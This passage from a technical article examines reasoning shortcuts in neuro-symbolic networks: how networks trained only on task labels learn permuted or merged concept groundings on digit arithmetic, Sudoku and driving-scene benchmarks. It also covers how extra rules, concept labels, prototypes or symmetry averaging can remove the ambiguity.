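Counting groundings shows which wrong meanings a network could learn while still getting every label right, but not which of them training produces. Xu tested this on digit sums and products by comparing the errors of trained networks with the orbits. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Other groups have published experiments in which networks learned wrong concepts for a whole task. They didn't set out to test the symmetry account, but their results often show what kind of wrong grounding the networks learned.

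### Misread digits that leave the label correct

Xu trained networks in the style of DeepProbLog. The same small network reads each digit image separately, and training uses only the label of the pair. For each rule, Xu trained ten networks that started from different random weights and saw different sets of 6,000 random pairs. All ten got more than 99.8% of their training labels right. Xu then tested every network on the same 2,000 new pairs, 20 for each of the 100 possible combinations of two digits. Xu also repeated the experiment with a separate network for each position in the pair.

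| Rule and design | Both digits right | Digits wrong, label right | Digits wrong, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum, one shared network | 19,353 | 0 | 647 |
| product, one shared network | 19,398 | 94 | 508 |
| sum, separate networks | 19,312 | 1 | 687 |
| product, separate networks | 19,264 | 101 | 635 |

With all pairs available, neither rule allows a wrong grounding, and the networks learned the right one. They read both digits correctly in about 97% of the pairs. The 94 errors in the third column are therefore misreadings of single images. For example, one network read a 7 next to a 0 as a 2, and the product was still 0.

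All 94 errors occurred when the true product was 0, the only label whose assignments form more than one orbit if each position can have its own relabeling. The networks made no errors in 34,800 test readings for the other 48 labels with more than one assignment. At first sight, the symmetry analysis exactly matches the behavior of real networks.

The match is weaker than it looks, because a single orbit doesn't rule out errors. It implies only that a symmetry relates any label-preserving error to the truth. The analysis that best fits the shared network also predicts poorly where errors occur. If both positions must use the same relabeling, twelve more labels, such as the sum 2, have several orbits. The shared networks made no label-preserving errors at these labels in 12,000 readings, and neither did the separate networks.

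In 66 of the 94 errors (70%), symmetry relates the predicted digits to the true ones. Here the network read the 0 correctly and mistook the other digit for a different nonzero digit. In 26 of the other 28 errors, it read a nonzero digit as a 0, and in the remaining two it misread one of a pair of zeros.

A share of 70% doesn't support the symmetry account, because random mistakes would produce a higher one. If a network misread a 7 next to a 0 and was equally likely to choose any of the nine wrong digits, its answer would be in the same orbit as 7 eight times out of nine, or 89% of the time. The real networks chose 0, the only wrong digit outside that orbit, more often than one time in nine. The loss may contribute to this, since a network that isn't yet certain about one image can raise the probability of the product 0 by reading the other image as a 0 too.

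### Why the errors gather at zero

Xu explains the location of the errors by the absorbing element, 0. If one factor is 0, misreading the other leaves the label right, whereas any other label stays right only if two misreadings compensate for each other. In the addition task, these networks misread about 1.6% of the images, so they would misread both images in only about one pair in 4,000, and most of those errors would change the sum. It is therefore not surprising that 20,000 readings contained no compensating errors.

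To separate this effect from anything special about training, Xu simulated errors for each trained network. The simulation drew errors for the two images independently, using the rates at which the network confused each digit with the others. Of the simulated errors that preserved the label, 99.9% occurred where the product was 0. The location of the errors therefore follows from the multiplication rule and ordinary misreadings, without reference to orbits.

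The simulation gave 6.2 such errors per network, while the real networks made 9.4, and the real count was higher for all ten networks. A rough calculation agrees with the simulated figure. The networks misread about 1.5% of the images in the product task, so the 360 of the 2,000 test pairs that contain exactly one 0 should give between five and six errors. The pairs of two zeros add about half an error. Xu suggests that training coordinates the errors in the two positions, but presents this as an interpretation, not a measured result.

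This interpretation is hard to defend, because each network reads one image at a time and can't read a 7 differently during the test just because there is a 0 next to it. If it misread more images next to zeros than its average would predict, those images must have been harder to read. The agreement between the ten runs doesn't rule this out, because every network saw the same 2,000 test pairs, and a few badly written digits next to zeros would raise the count for all of them.

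Another of Xu's experiments fits this simpler explanation. Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of 0, by shifting every digit three steps around the circle of ten before multiplying. After retraining, all 33 label-preserving errors occurred at the label that a 7 now forces, and none at the label for 0. The errors therefore depend on which value is absorbing, not on the shape of the digit 0. But there were only 3.3 errors per network, about a third as many as before. If training on an absorbing value caused the extra errors, one would expect about as many with 7 as with 0. If hard images caused them, the number would change, because different images are next to the 7s.

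Training separate networks tests whether the location of the errors depends on the design. These networks can use a different relabeling in each position, which gives them more ways to go wrong, but all 101 of their errors on products also occurred at product 0. A symmetry relates the prediction to the truth in 72 of them (71%). The difference between 94 and 101 errors is within the variation between runs. The only error on sums came from a pair of networks that read a 2 and a 7 as a 7 and a 2, which a symmetry also explains.

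Xu also tried to reduce the errors during training. Labeling the digits in a quarter of the training pairs with product 0 left 101 errors, against 94 without the labels. A penalty on uncertain predictions for the digit next to a 0 had no effect either, with 95 errors against 93 without it. According to Xu, the networks already classify each digit well because they learn it from the nine-tenths of its pairs in which the other digit isn't 0.

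As with the predictions about orbits, the ones for these experiments carry no independent timestamp.

### Scenes in which every error had to fit

In a second experiment, Xu used the rule from rsbench's CLE4EVR task, that two objects must match in color, shape and material. There are two colors, three shapes and two materials. Xu replaced the rendered images with a random list of numbers for each property and added enough noise to produce many errors.

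Twenty networks each read 1,500 new scenes with matching objects. In 20,223 of these 30,000 readings, the network reported a match but got the properties wrong, and in every such case a symmetry related the report to the true scene. This was guaranteed whatever the networks had learned, because the twelve possible matching scenes form a single orbit, meaning that a symmetry relates any two of them. The result shows that Xu's program classifies errors consistently, but it is not evidence about trained networks.

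The rule also allows 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 consistent relabelings of the properties, such as exchanging the two colors for both objects. A network that learned one of these would get every label right but misread most scenes. The total of 20,223 doesn't separate such groundings from errors caused by noise.

These errors show how much the share explained by symmetry depends on how symmetry is defined. Takemura and colleagues require one permutation of one set of symbols for all concepts, but this task has two colors and three shapes. Padding the shorter lists with unused values makes their definition apply. Symmetry then fails to explain 88.5% of the errors when the two objects share their networks and 78.1% when they don't.

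### How often networks learn a wrong grounding

Only the intended grounding fits the labels in Xu's digit tasks, but in 2023 Marconato and colleagues had tested two tasks where many groundings fit, three-bit parity and digit addition. They trained networks with DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and Semantic Loss, a method that penalizes a network for concept values that break the rules. The training data included every combination of concepts. They kept training from new starting points until they had 30 runs of each kind with a likelihood of at least 0.95, then checked how many had learned a shortcut.

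| Task and design | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| three-bit parity, all bits read together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| addition, both digits read together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| either task, each concept read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros agree with the counts for a shared network, where only the intended grounding fits the labels in each task. The first row is also expected from the counts, since 65,536 groundings fit the parity labels when one network reads all the bits together, and only one of them is right.

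In the second row, a network that reads both digits at once has about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ groundings that fit the sums. If training picked one at random, a run would almost never find the intended one, but about one run in six with Semantic Loss did. The number of groundings is therefore a poor predictor of how likely a network is to learn a particular one.

In three-bit parity, only 4! × 4! = 576 of the 65,536 groundings (0.9%) are one-to-one. Marconato and colleagues describe the networks that read everything together as collapsing all the true combinations for some labels into a single combination. No symmetry can do this, because symmetries are one-to-one.

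They also trained networks on just three pairs of digits. With the sums as labels, the F1 score for the concepts was 0 under all three methods. With the products, it was between 0.38 and 0.78, and one of the digits was never read correctly by Semantic Loss or Logic Tensor Networks.

### Merged digits on MNIST-EvenOdd

MNIST-EvenOdd is the best test of whether networks tend to learn a symmetry rather than a merging, because its rules allow both. Of the 36 groundings that fit its sums, only the intended one and the shift by 5 are one-to-one.

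Marconato and colleagues reported F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.99 for the labels and less than 0.01 for the concepts. Any wrong reading of the even digits that fits the sums gets all five of them wrong, and the same holds for the odd digits. A concept score near zero therefore means that the networks got both the even and the odd digits wrong, which leaves 25 of the 36 groundings. One of the 25 is the shift by 5, and the other 24 merge digits.

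*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) repeated the task and also measured concept collapse, a score that rises as a network merges more concepts. DeepProbLog averaged 0.67, Semantic Loss 0.68, Logic Tensor Networks 0.79, and a fourth design, which builds the constraints into the network's output, 0.73. A one-to-one relabeling such as the shift by 5 scores 0, so the shift cannot have been the usual outcome.

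They also suggest which groundings the networks did learn. If the score is the share of the ten symbols that a network never uses, 0.70 means that it uses only three. Exactly two of the 36 groundings use only three symbols, and none uses fewer.

| Grounding | Symbols for the digits 0 to 9 | Share of symbols unused | Correct sums for one even and one odd digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| intended | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 100% |
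| shift by 5 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 52% |
| only 3, 5 and 7 | 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7 | 0.70 | 0% |
| only 2, 4 and 6 | 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6 | 0.70 | 0% |

The averages for DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss are consistent with most networks using three symbols and some using four. The averages for the other two designs are higher than any grounding that fits all the sums allows, so some of those networks must also have got training labels wrong. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia added a reconstruction loss, which in theory rules out merging, DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks all scored 0.70.

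There is a plausible but untested reason why a network would start with the third grounding in the table. Before it can tell a 0 from a 6, it can get their sum right by reading both as 3, and it can get 2 + 8 right by reading both as 5. To learn the shift by 5, it has to distinguish all ten digits, although the labels never require it to.

The merged groundings also predict errors on pairs of an even and an odd digit, which the training data leave out. On such pairs, both groundings with three symbols would always give a wrong sum, while the shift by 5 would still give the right sum about half the time, as when 0 + 9 becomes 5 + 4. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) tested networks on these pairs in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*. Their baseline, soft grounding, keeps a guess at the concepts for each training example, changes it step by step among the values that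 fit the label, and trains the network on the result. It got 5% of the new sums right, and a version with several guesses per example got 4%.

Their networks still read 27% of the digits correctly, more than either three-symbol grounding allows, though the results varied widely between runs. The F1 score for the digits was lower, at 0.18 and 0.16 for the two versions, which is typical of networks that overuse some symbols and neglect others. The networks had probably merged some digits without settling on any one of the 36 groundings.

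### Shapes, colors and road scenes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia found a similar collapse on rsbench's Kandinsky task, where the network reads the shape and color of each object. Three methods trained without concept labels reached a concept accuracy of 35% to 39%, with collapse scores between 0.64 and 0.73. With three shapes and three colors, a network that gave every object the same shape and color would be about 33% accurate and leave two-thirds of the values unused.

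Some of the collapsed runs had not learned the task, so their errors cannot be shortcuts. A network that classifies every object as a red circle finds the same number of matches in every figure, so it labels every example positive and gets the negative ones wrong.

On the real dashcam images of BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.71 for DeepProbLog's actions and 0.39 for its concepts. Shortcuts don't explain the whole gap, because the images and their annotations are difficult, and a network trained directly on concept labels reached only 0.60 for the concepts. But for some actions, they found that DeepProbLog predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's collapse score for the same task was 0.82.

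Negating "follow" and permuting the four kinds of obstacle are both reversible, so neither could cause this. It is closer to the simplified example of the car that reports everything as a red light than to an exchange of pedestrians and red lights.

### Tasks in which networks did learn a permutation

Galván-López and colleagues also tested soft grounding on 4 × 4 Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, with labels that show only whether a board is valid. The networks classified about 75% of the boards correctly but read only 32% of the digits correctly, or 27% with several guesses per example. Galván-López and colleagues attribute the errors to the freedom to permute the digits.

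The reported results support this. There are 24 ways to match four symbols to four digits, and a random matching gets a quarter of the digits right on average. The F1 scores for the digits were almost identical to the accuracies, which is consistent with a one-to-one relabeling of digits that appear equally often. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the two measures differed more.

A network that only permuted the digits would classify every board correctly, so permutation alone doesn't explain the 75%. Each board has 16 cells, and misreading one cell of a valid board usually makes it look invalid. If a network sorts 96% of the images into the right group, whatever name it gives the group, the probability that it reads all 16 cells of a board consistently is 0.96¹⁶, or about 52%. If half of the boards are valid and the network recognizes nearly all the invalid ones, it classifies about 76% of the boards correctly.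 The same calculation works for another network in the paper that had a labeled example of each digit. It read 98.8% of the digits correctly, which predicts a board accuracy of 91%, the same as the measured value.

So the networks had probably learned to tell the four digits apart but assigned them the wrong labels. Similarly, 11 of 20 networks reversed odd and even on the two-bit parity task in the homotopy preprint.

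In both tasks, the rule prevents merging, so the only wrong groundings available to a network that reads each image separately are permutations. The rule in MNIST-EvenOdd allows digits to be merged, and the networks merged them even though a symmetric alternative was available.

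## Removing the ambiguity with more rules or a few labels

In the odd-and-even test, 11 of 20 networks learned the reversed convention because the XOR labels fit both conventions equally well. Developers can remove this ambiguity by giving each pair a second label from a different rule, such as the AND of the two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. A network that reverses the convention reads 1, 1 as 0, 0. The XOR is 0 either way, but the AND comes out as 0 instead of 1, so the reversed network can no longer fit all the labels.

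### Training on two rules at once

Suppose that every input has a label from each of two rules, β₁ and β₂, over the same concepts. A relabeling σ leaves both labels unchanged exactly when β₁(σ(c)) = β₁(c) and β₂(σ(c)) = β₂(c) for every combination c of concept values. The symmetries of the two tasks together are therefore exactly those that the rules share.

Two rules that each leave the digits ambiguous can determine them when used together. The last digit of a sum stays the same if every digit d is read as d + 5 (mod 10), and the last digit of a product stays the same if every d is read as 10 − d, with 0 unchanged. Only the correct reading preserves both, so a shared network that fits both labels for all pairs must read every digit correctly.

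In the driving example, a second task can improve safety by removing the ambiguity about pedestrians. Suppose the developers also train the car on emergency scenes, where it may go whenever no pedestrian is on the street, and the rule receives the emergency signal directly instead of through the network. The label for a red light alone is then "stop" in ordinary traffic and "go" in an emergency, while the label for a pedestrian is "stop" in both. Only "pedestrian only" and "pedestrian and red light" still share both labels. The number of groundings for a network that reads the whole scene falls from 27 to 2 × 2 = 4. All four report pedestrians correctly and differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is on the street.

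Two of these four groundings merge combinations, for example by reporting a red light with every pedestrian. Merged groundings can remain even when the two tasks have no symmetry in common. Suppose the four sums of MNIST-Half are split into one task with 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 2 + 3, and another with only 2 + 4. If each digit must have its own symbol, the first task allows swapping 2 and 3. The second allows swapping 2 and 4, along with any rearrangement of 0, 1 and 3. The tasks share only the relabeling that changes nothing. But a network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 still gets all four sums right, and so does the other merged grounding of MNIST-Half. A developer who only counted symmetries would wrongly conclude that the two tasks fix the digits.

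Training on a separate label for each rule can also leave less ambiguity than training on one combined label. Suppose the rules are "a or b" and "a or not b". Neither rule lets the network negate a concept, so the two labels together don't either. But a single label that is "yes" when both rules hold equals a, and it doesn't constrain what the network learns for b. Xu proves that joining rules in this way keeps every symmetry they share and can add new ones. In one of the preprint's examples, two rules share 8 symmetries and their conjunction has 64. Joining rules is also what made the concept "follow" irrelevant to the driving rule.

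### How many concept labels a symmetry requires

If no suitable second rule exists, developers can label some of the concepts directly. Labeling images of a 4 requires the network to report 4 for them, which rules out every symmetry that changes 4. To remove the ambiguity completely, developers must label enough values that only the identity leaves every one of them unchanged. Group theorists call such a set of values a base.

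| Rule, with each image read separately | Symmetries, including the identity | Labels needed | Which values work |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 2 | 1 | either |
| three symbols in a circle | 3 | 1 | any |
| last digit of a sum | 2 | 1 | any |
| last digit of a product | 2 | 1 | any except 0 and 5 |
| four images whose symbols add up to 3 in pairs | 8 | 2 | one from each pair |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 24 | 3 | any three |
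| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 362,880 | 8 | any eight |
| parity of a sum, with one symbol per digit | 28,800 | 8 | four even and four odd |

One label is enough to rule out the shift d → d + 5, because the shift moves every digit. The relabeling d → 10 − d leaves 0 and 5 unchanged, so labels for those two digits can't rule it out. In Sudoku, any two unlabeled digits can still be swapped, so seven labels are too few. Eight are enough, because only one symbol remains for the last digit.

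These numbers cover symmetries but not merging, where the network uses the same symbol for more than one digit. If merging is allowed, an unlabeled digit in the parity-of-a-sum task can take any of the five symbols with the right parity, so all ten digits need labels. On MNIST-EvenOdd, labeling one 0 removes the shift by 5 and 29 other shortcuts. The remaining five read the even digits correctly but merge others, and a label for any odd digit removes them.

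Using one label for a whole kind of image also requires that the network already treat those images alike. A network that has learned from Sudoku to sort pictures into nine groups needs only a name for each group. The driving rule gives the network no reason to sort scenes by "follow", so it would have to learn that concept from labeled images alone. Extra labels also don't necessarily help when the network misreads individual images, as Xu's experiment with products showed.

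### Choosing which labels to ask for

Takemura and colleagues derive general limits on how many labels developers need. In their setting, each query asks a person for the correct symbol for one kind of image, and later queries can depend on earlier answers. Suppose there are r symbols and k one-to-one shortcuts, so that k + 1 mappings satisfy the rules. Each answer is one of r symbols, so q answers can distinguish at most r^q mappings. A strategy guaranteed to identify the intended mapping therefore needs at least log_r(k + 1) queries, rounded up.

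The upper limit on labels is the number of kinds of image in dispute, meaning those that at least two valid mappings give different symbols. Asking about each of these kinds always identifies the intended mapping. If the mappings are one-to-one, developers can skip the last kind, because only one symbol remains for it.

In the four-image example, the symbols for 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must those for 1 and 2. There are seven shortcuts and four symbols, so the lower limit is log₄ 8 = 1.5, which rounds up to 2. All four kinds of image are in dispute. Two queries are enough:

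1. Ask for the symbol for images of a 0. The answer, 0, leaves only the mappings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 2, 1, 3.
2. Ask for the symbol for images of a 1. The answer, 1, leaves only 0, 1, 2, 3.

Asking about 3 after 0 would waste a query, because the sum already determines the symbol for 3. Takemura and colleagues suggest asking about the kind of image for which the remaining mappings differ most. At the start, each kind of image has four possible symbols, so any of them can be asked about first. After the answer for 0, only 1 and 2 are still ambiguous. This strategy never needs more queries than the number of shortcuts or the number of ambiguous kinds of image, whichever is smaller.

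The number of labels needed can fall between the two limits. For 9 × 9 Sudoku, the lower limit is log₉ 362,880, or about 5.8, which rounds up to 6, and the upper limit is 9. The true number is 8, because each label rules out only one symbol for each remaining digit. The strategy also requires a list of all valid mappings. If the list is incomplete, the labels may rule out all but one mapping on it and still allow others that the search missed.

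### Adding labels automatically

Takemura and colleagues also wrote a procedure that chooses the labels automatically. It first runs the verification program described earlier and stops if the program finds no shortcut. Otherwise, it picks a kind of image that the shortcut gets wrong and adds a rule that assigns it the correct symbol. They call this pinning. Then it runs the verification again.

In the four-image example, the program might first find the shortcut 0, 2, 1, 3. Pinning 1 to its correct symbol also forces the symbol for 2, which leaves 3, 1, 2, 0 as the only shortcut. Pinning 0 removes that one. Each pin rules out at least the shortcut that prompted it and keeps the intended mapping, so the procedure needs at most k pins.

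They tested it on eight tasks from rsbench and compared it with random pinning. In these runs, several kinds of image could share a symbol, so the pins also had to rule out groundings that merged them.

| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Pins from the procedure | Pins chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
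| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | never repaired | 7.1 on average, in 80% of runs |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 | never repaired |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | never repaired | never repaired |

The arithmetic results match the hand counts. One pin on 2, 3 or 4 determines the rest of MNIST-Half, and MNIST-EvenOdd needs pins on one even and one odd digit. If the system already forces each digit to have its own symbol, MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math need no pins. Takemura and colleagues mention separate work by two of them that builds this one-to-one mapping into training. The procedure considers only pins, so it misses simpler fixes, such as adding the single example 0 + 1 = 1, which removes the ambiguity in MNIST-EvenOdd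 without any digit labels.

For Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the procedure pinned every output. This amounts to labeling every concept, which the rules were supposed to avoid. The real tasks may need fewer labels, because these tests used only two to eight invented samples per task and reduced Kandinsky from 18 concepts to 8. Even so, no amount of driving data with action labels will teach the network the concept "follow". One of BDD-OIA's 21 pins could be unnecessary, because "road clear" can be worked out from the four kinds of obstacle.

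The cap of 10,000 solutions makes the large counts in the table lower bounds, but it doesn't explain the failed repairs, since the procedure needs only one shortcut per round. The difficulty of the tasks doesn't explain them either. Once the procedure has pinned an output, no remaining shortcut can get that output wrong, so every pin goes to a new output. For 21 outputs, 21 pins should always be enough, and for the 8 outputs of CLE4EVR, 8 should be enough. Takemura and colleagues allowed 100 rounds. They attribute the failure on SDD-OIA to weak rules that let each pin remove too few mappings, but by this argument the published procedure would still finish. The program they ran probably differs from the description in some way.

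The CLE4EVR figure of 5,759 is also hard to interpret. A one-to-one mapping for eight outputs requires eight symbols, but Xu points out that the task has ten values of four types (two colors, three shapes, two materials and three sizes). The paper doesn't explain how it turned these into a single set of eight, and Xu could not reconstruct the encoding from the public files.

### The cost of a guarantee

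The verification program took about half a second on the largest tasks, but no known method is fast for all possible rules. Takemura and colleagues prove three results about the worst case.

- Deciding whether the intended mapping is the only valid one is coNP-complete. If the answer is no, a second valid mapping proves it, and anyone can check that mapping quickly. If the answer is yes, no comparably short proof is known that works in general. A fast method for every set of rules would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.
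- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true.
- Finding the smallest set of pins from a given list is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also imply P = NP.

The uniqueness proof translates a logical formula into a set of rules. Each variable becomes two outputs and two symbols, "true" and "false", so that a one-to-one mapping corresponds to a choice of truth values. The intended mapping stands for "every variable is true" and is always valid. Any other mapping is valid only if its truth values satisfy the formula. An extra variable that must be false keeps the intended mapping from counting as a solution. A shortcut therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution, and the number of shortcuts equals the number of solutions. The same construction therefore also proves the counting result.

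The result about pins relies on a list in which one entry can pin several outputs. Choosing the fewest entries that cover every output is a classic hard problem called set cover. The result doesn't apply directly to the repair procedure, which pins one output at a time and doesn't try to find the smallest set.

Xu studied how hard it is to find out whether rules have a symmetry when they are supplied as a compact logical circuit. Even for one particular yes/no concept, deciding whether it can be negated without affecting any label is coNP-complete. This is hard because any formula can be turned into the rule "x and the formula", where x is a new concept. If the formula can be true, x matters, and if it can't, the rule always gives "no" and x is irrelevant. Deciding whether x matters is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can ever be true. The problem is no easier in general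 when the developers already know that every other concept matters.

Deciding whether any symmetry exists is at least as hard, in a slightly weaker sense. The rule "x and the formula" can have symmetries that come from the formula itself, whether or not x matters. Xu's proof therefore adds random conditions that, with some probability, leave the formula with only one solution, which no negation can preserve. The problem could be harder still, because a single relabeling has to work for all assignments. For yes/no concepts, Xu shows that it is not among the hardest problems of this form unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. Its exact difficulty is still unknown.

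In rules that use only "and" and "or", without "not", changing a concept from "no" to "yes" can never turn the label from "yes" to "no". Suppose negating some set of concepts preserves every label. If all of these concepts start at "no", negating them sets them all to "yes" and leaves the label unchanged. Every assignment in between must then have the same label, so these concepts have no effect. For these rules, developers therefore only need to check whether each concept matters, a question Xu proves is coNP-complete. In the car's simple rule, "pedestrian or red light", both concepts matter, so the network can't negate either of them, although it can still swap them.

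### Labeled examples as prototypes

Prototype methods use a few labeled images of each concept value. The network averages its internal representations of these images to get a prototype for the value, and it classifies a new image by comparing it with the prototypes. Training on the answers then adjusts the representations, while the labeled images keep each symbol tied to its intended meaning. The labeled images also discourage the network from merging values, because to read every 2 and every 4 as a 3, it would have to place images of both digits closer to the prototype for 3 than to their own prototypes.

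Andolfi and Giunchiglia proposed this design for neuro-symbolic systems in 2025. They found that it improved the concepts considerably on MNIST-EvenOdd, Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, even with very few labeled examples.

### Keeping every symmetric reading

A system can also keep the ambiguity and report it. The homotopy preprint proposes keeping every symmetric reading in the inference instead of choosing one. For XOR, this amounts to averaging the network's reading with its negation. If σ negates both bits, the averaged probability of a combination c is

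½ p(c | x) + ½ p(σ(c) | x).

Since negation doesn't change the probability of any label, the average gives the same answers as the original network. If the original network is confident, then for an odd digit followed by an even one, the average gives probability ½ to "1, 0" and ½ to "0, 1". Both have the XOR label 1, so the average confidently predicts the label, but it gives only probability ½ to the first digit being odd. If someone reuses the concepts for AND, the average gives probability ½ to the correct answer for a pair of odd digits, while a network with the reversed convention would confidently give the wrong answer.

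The system has to average whole combinations, not individual bits. If a network predicts each bit independently with probability ½, it gives each of the four combinations a probability of ¼, and the label 1 has probability ½ for every input. This happened in the preprint's test, where pushing the network towards an even split reduced its accuracy to chance. Takemura and colleagues cite a more general 2025 result by van Krieken and colleagues that systems which treat concepts as independent can't correctly represent uncertainty about combinations of them.

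If the car's system averaged over the swap of pedestrians and red lights, it would assign a probability of ½ to each reading of a scene with only a pedestrian. Under the emergency rule, it would then be undecided between "stop" and "go", and the developers could program it to stop whenever it is undecided. With one labeled image of a pedestrian and no red light, they could determine which reading to keep.

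This method requires a list of the symmetries, which can be hard to find, and it works only if the network has learned the correct concepts up to a symmetry. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the networks appeared to merge digits instead. A network that classifies both 0 and 6 as 3 gets their sum right, but averaging its predictions with the same predictions shifted by 5, which make both digits 8, would split the probability equally between the correct sum, 6, and 16. The correct digits would still get zero probability.
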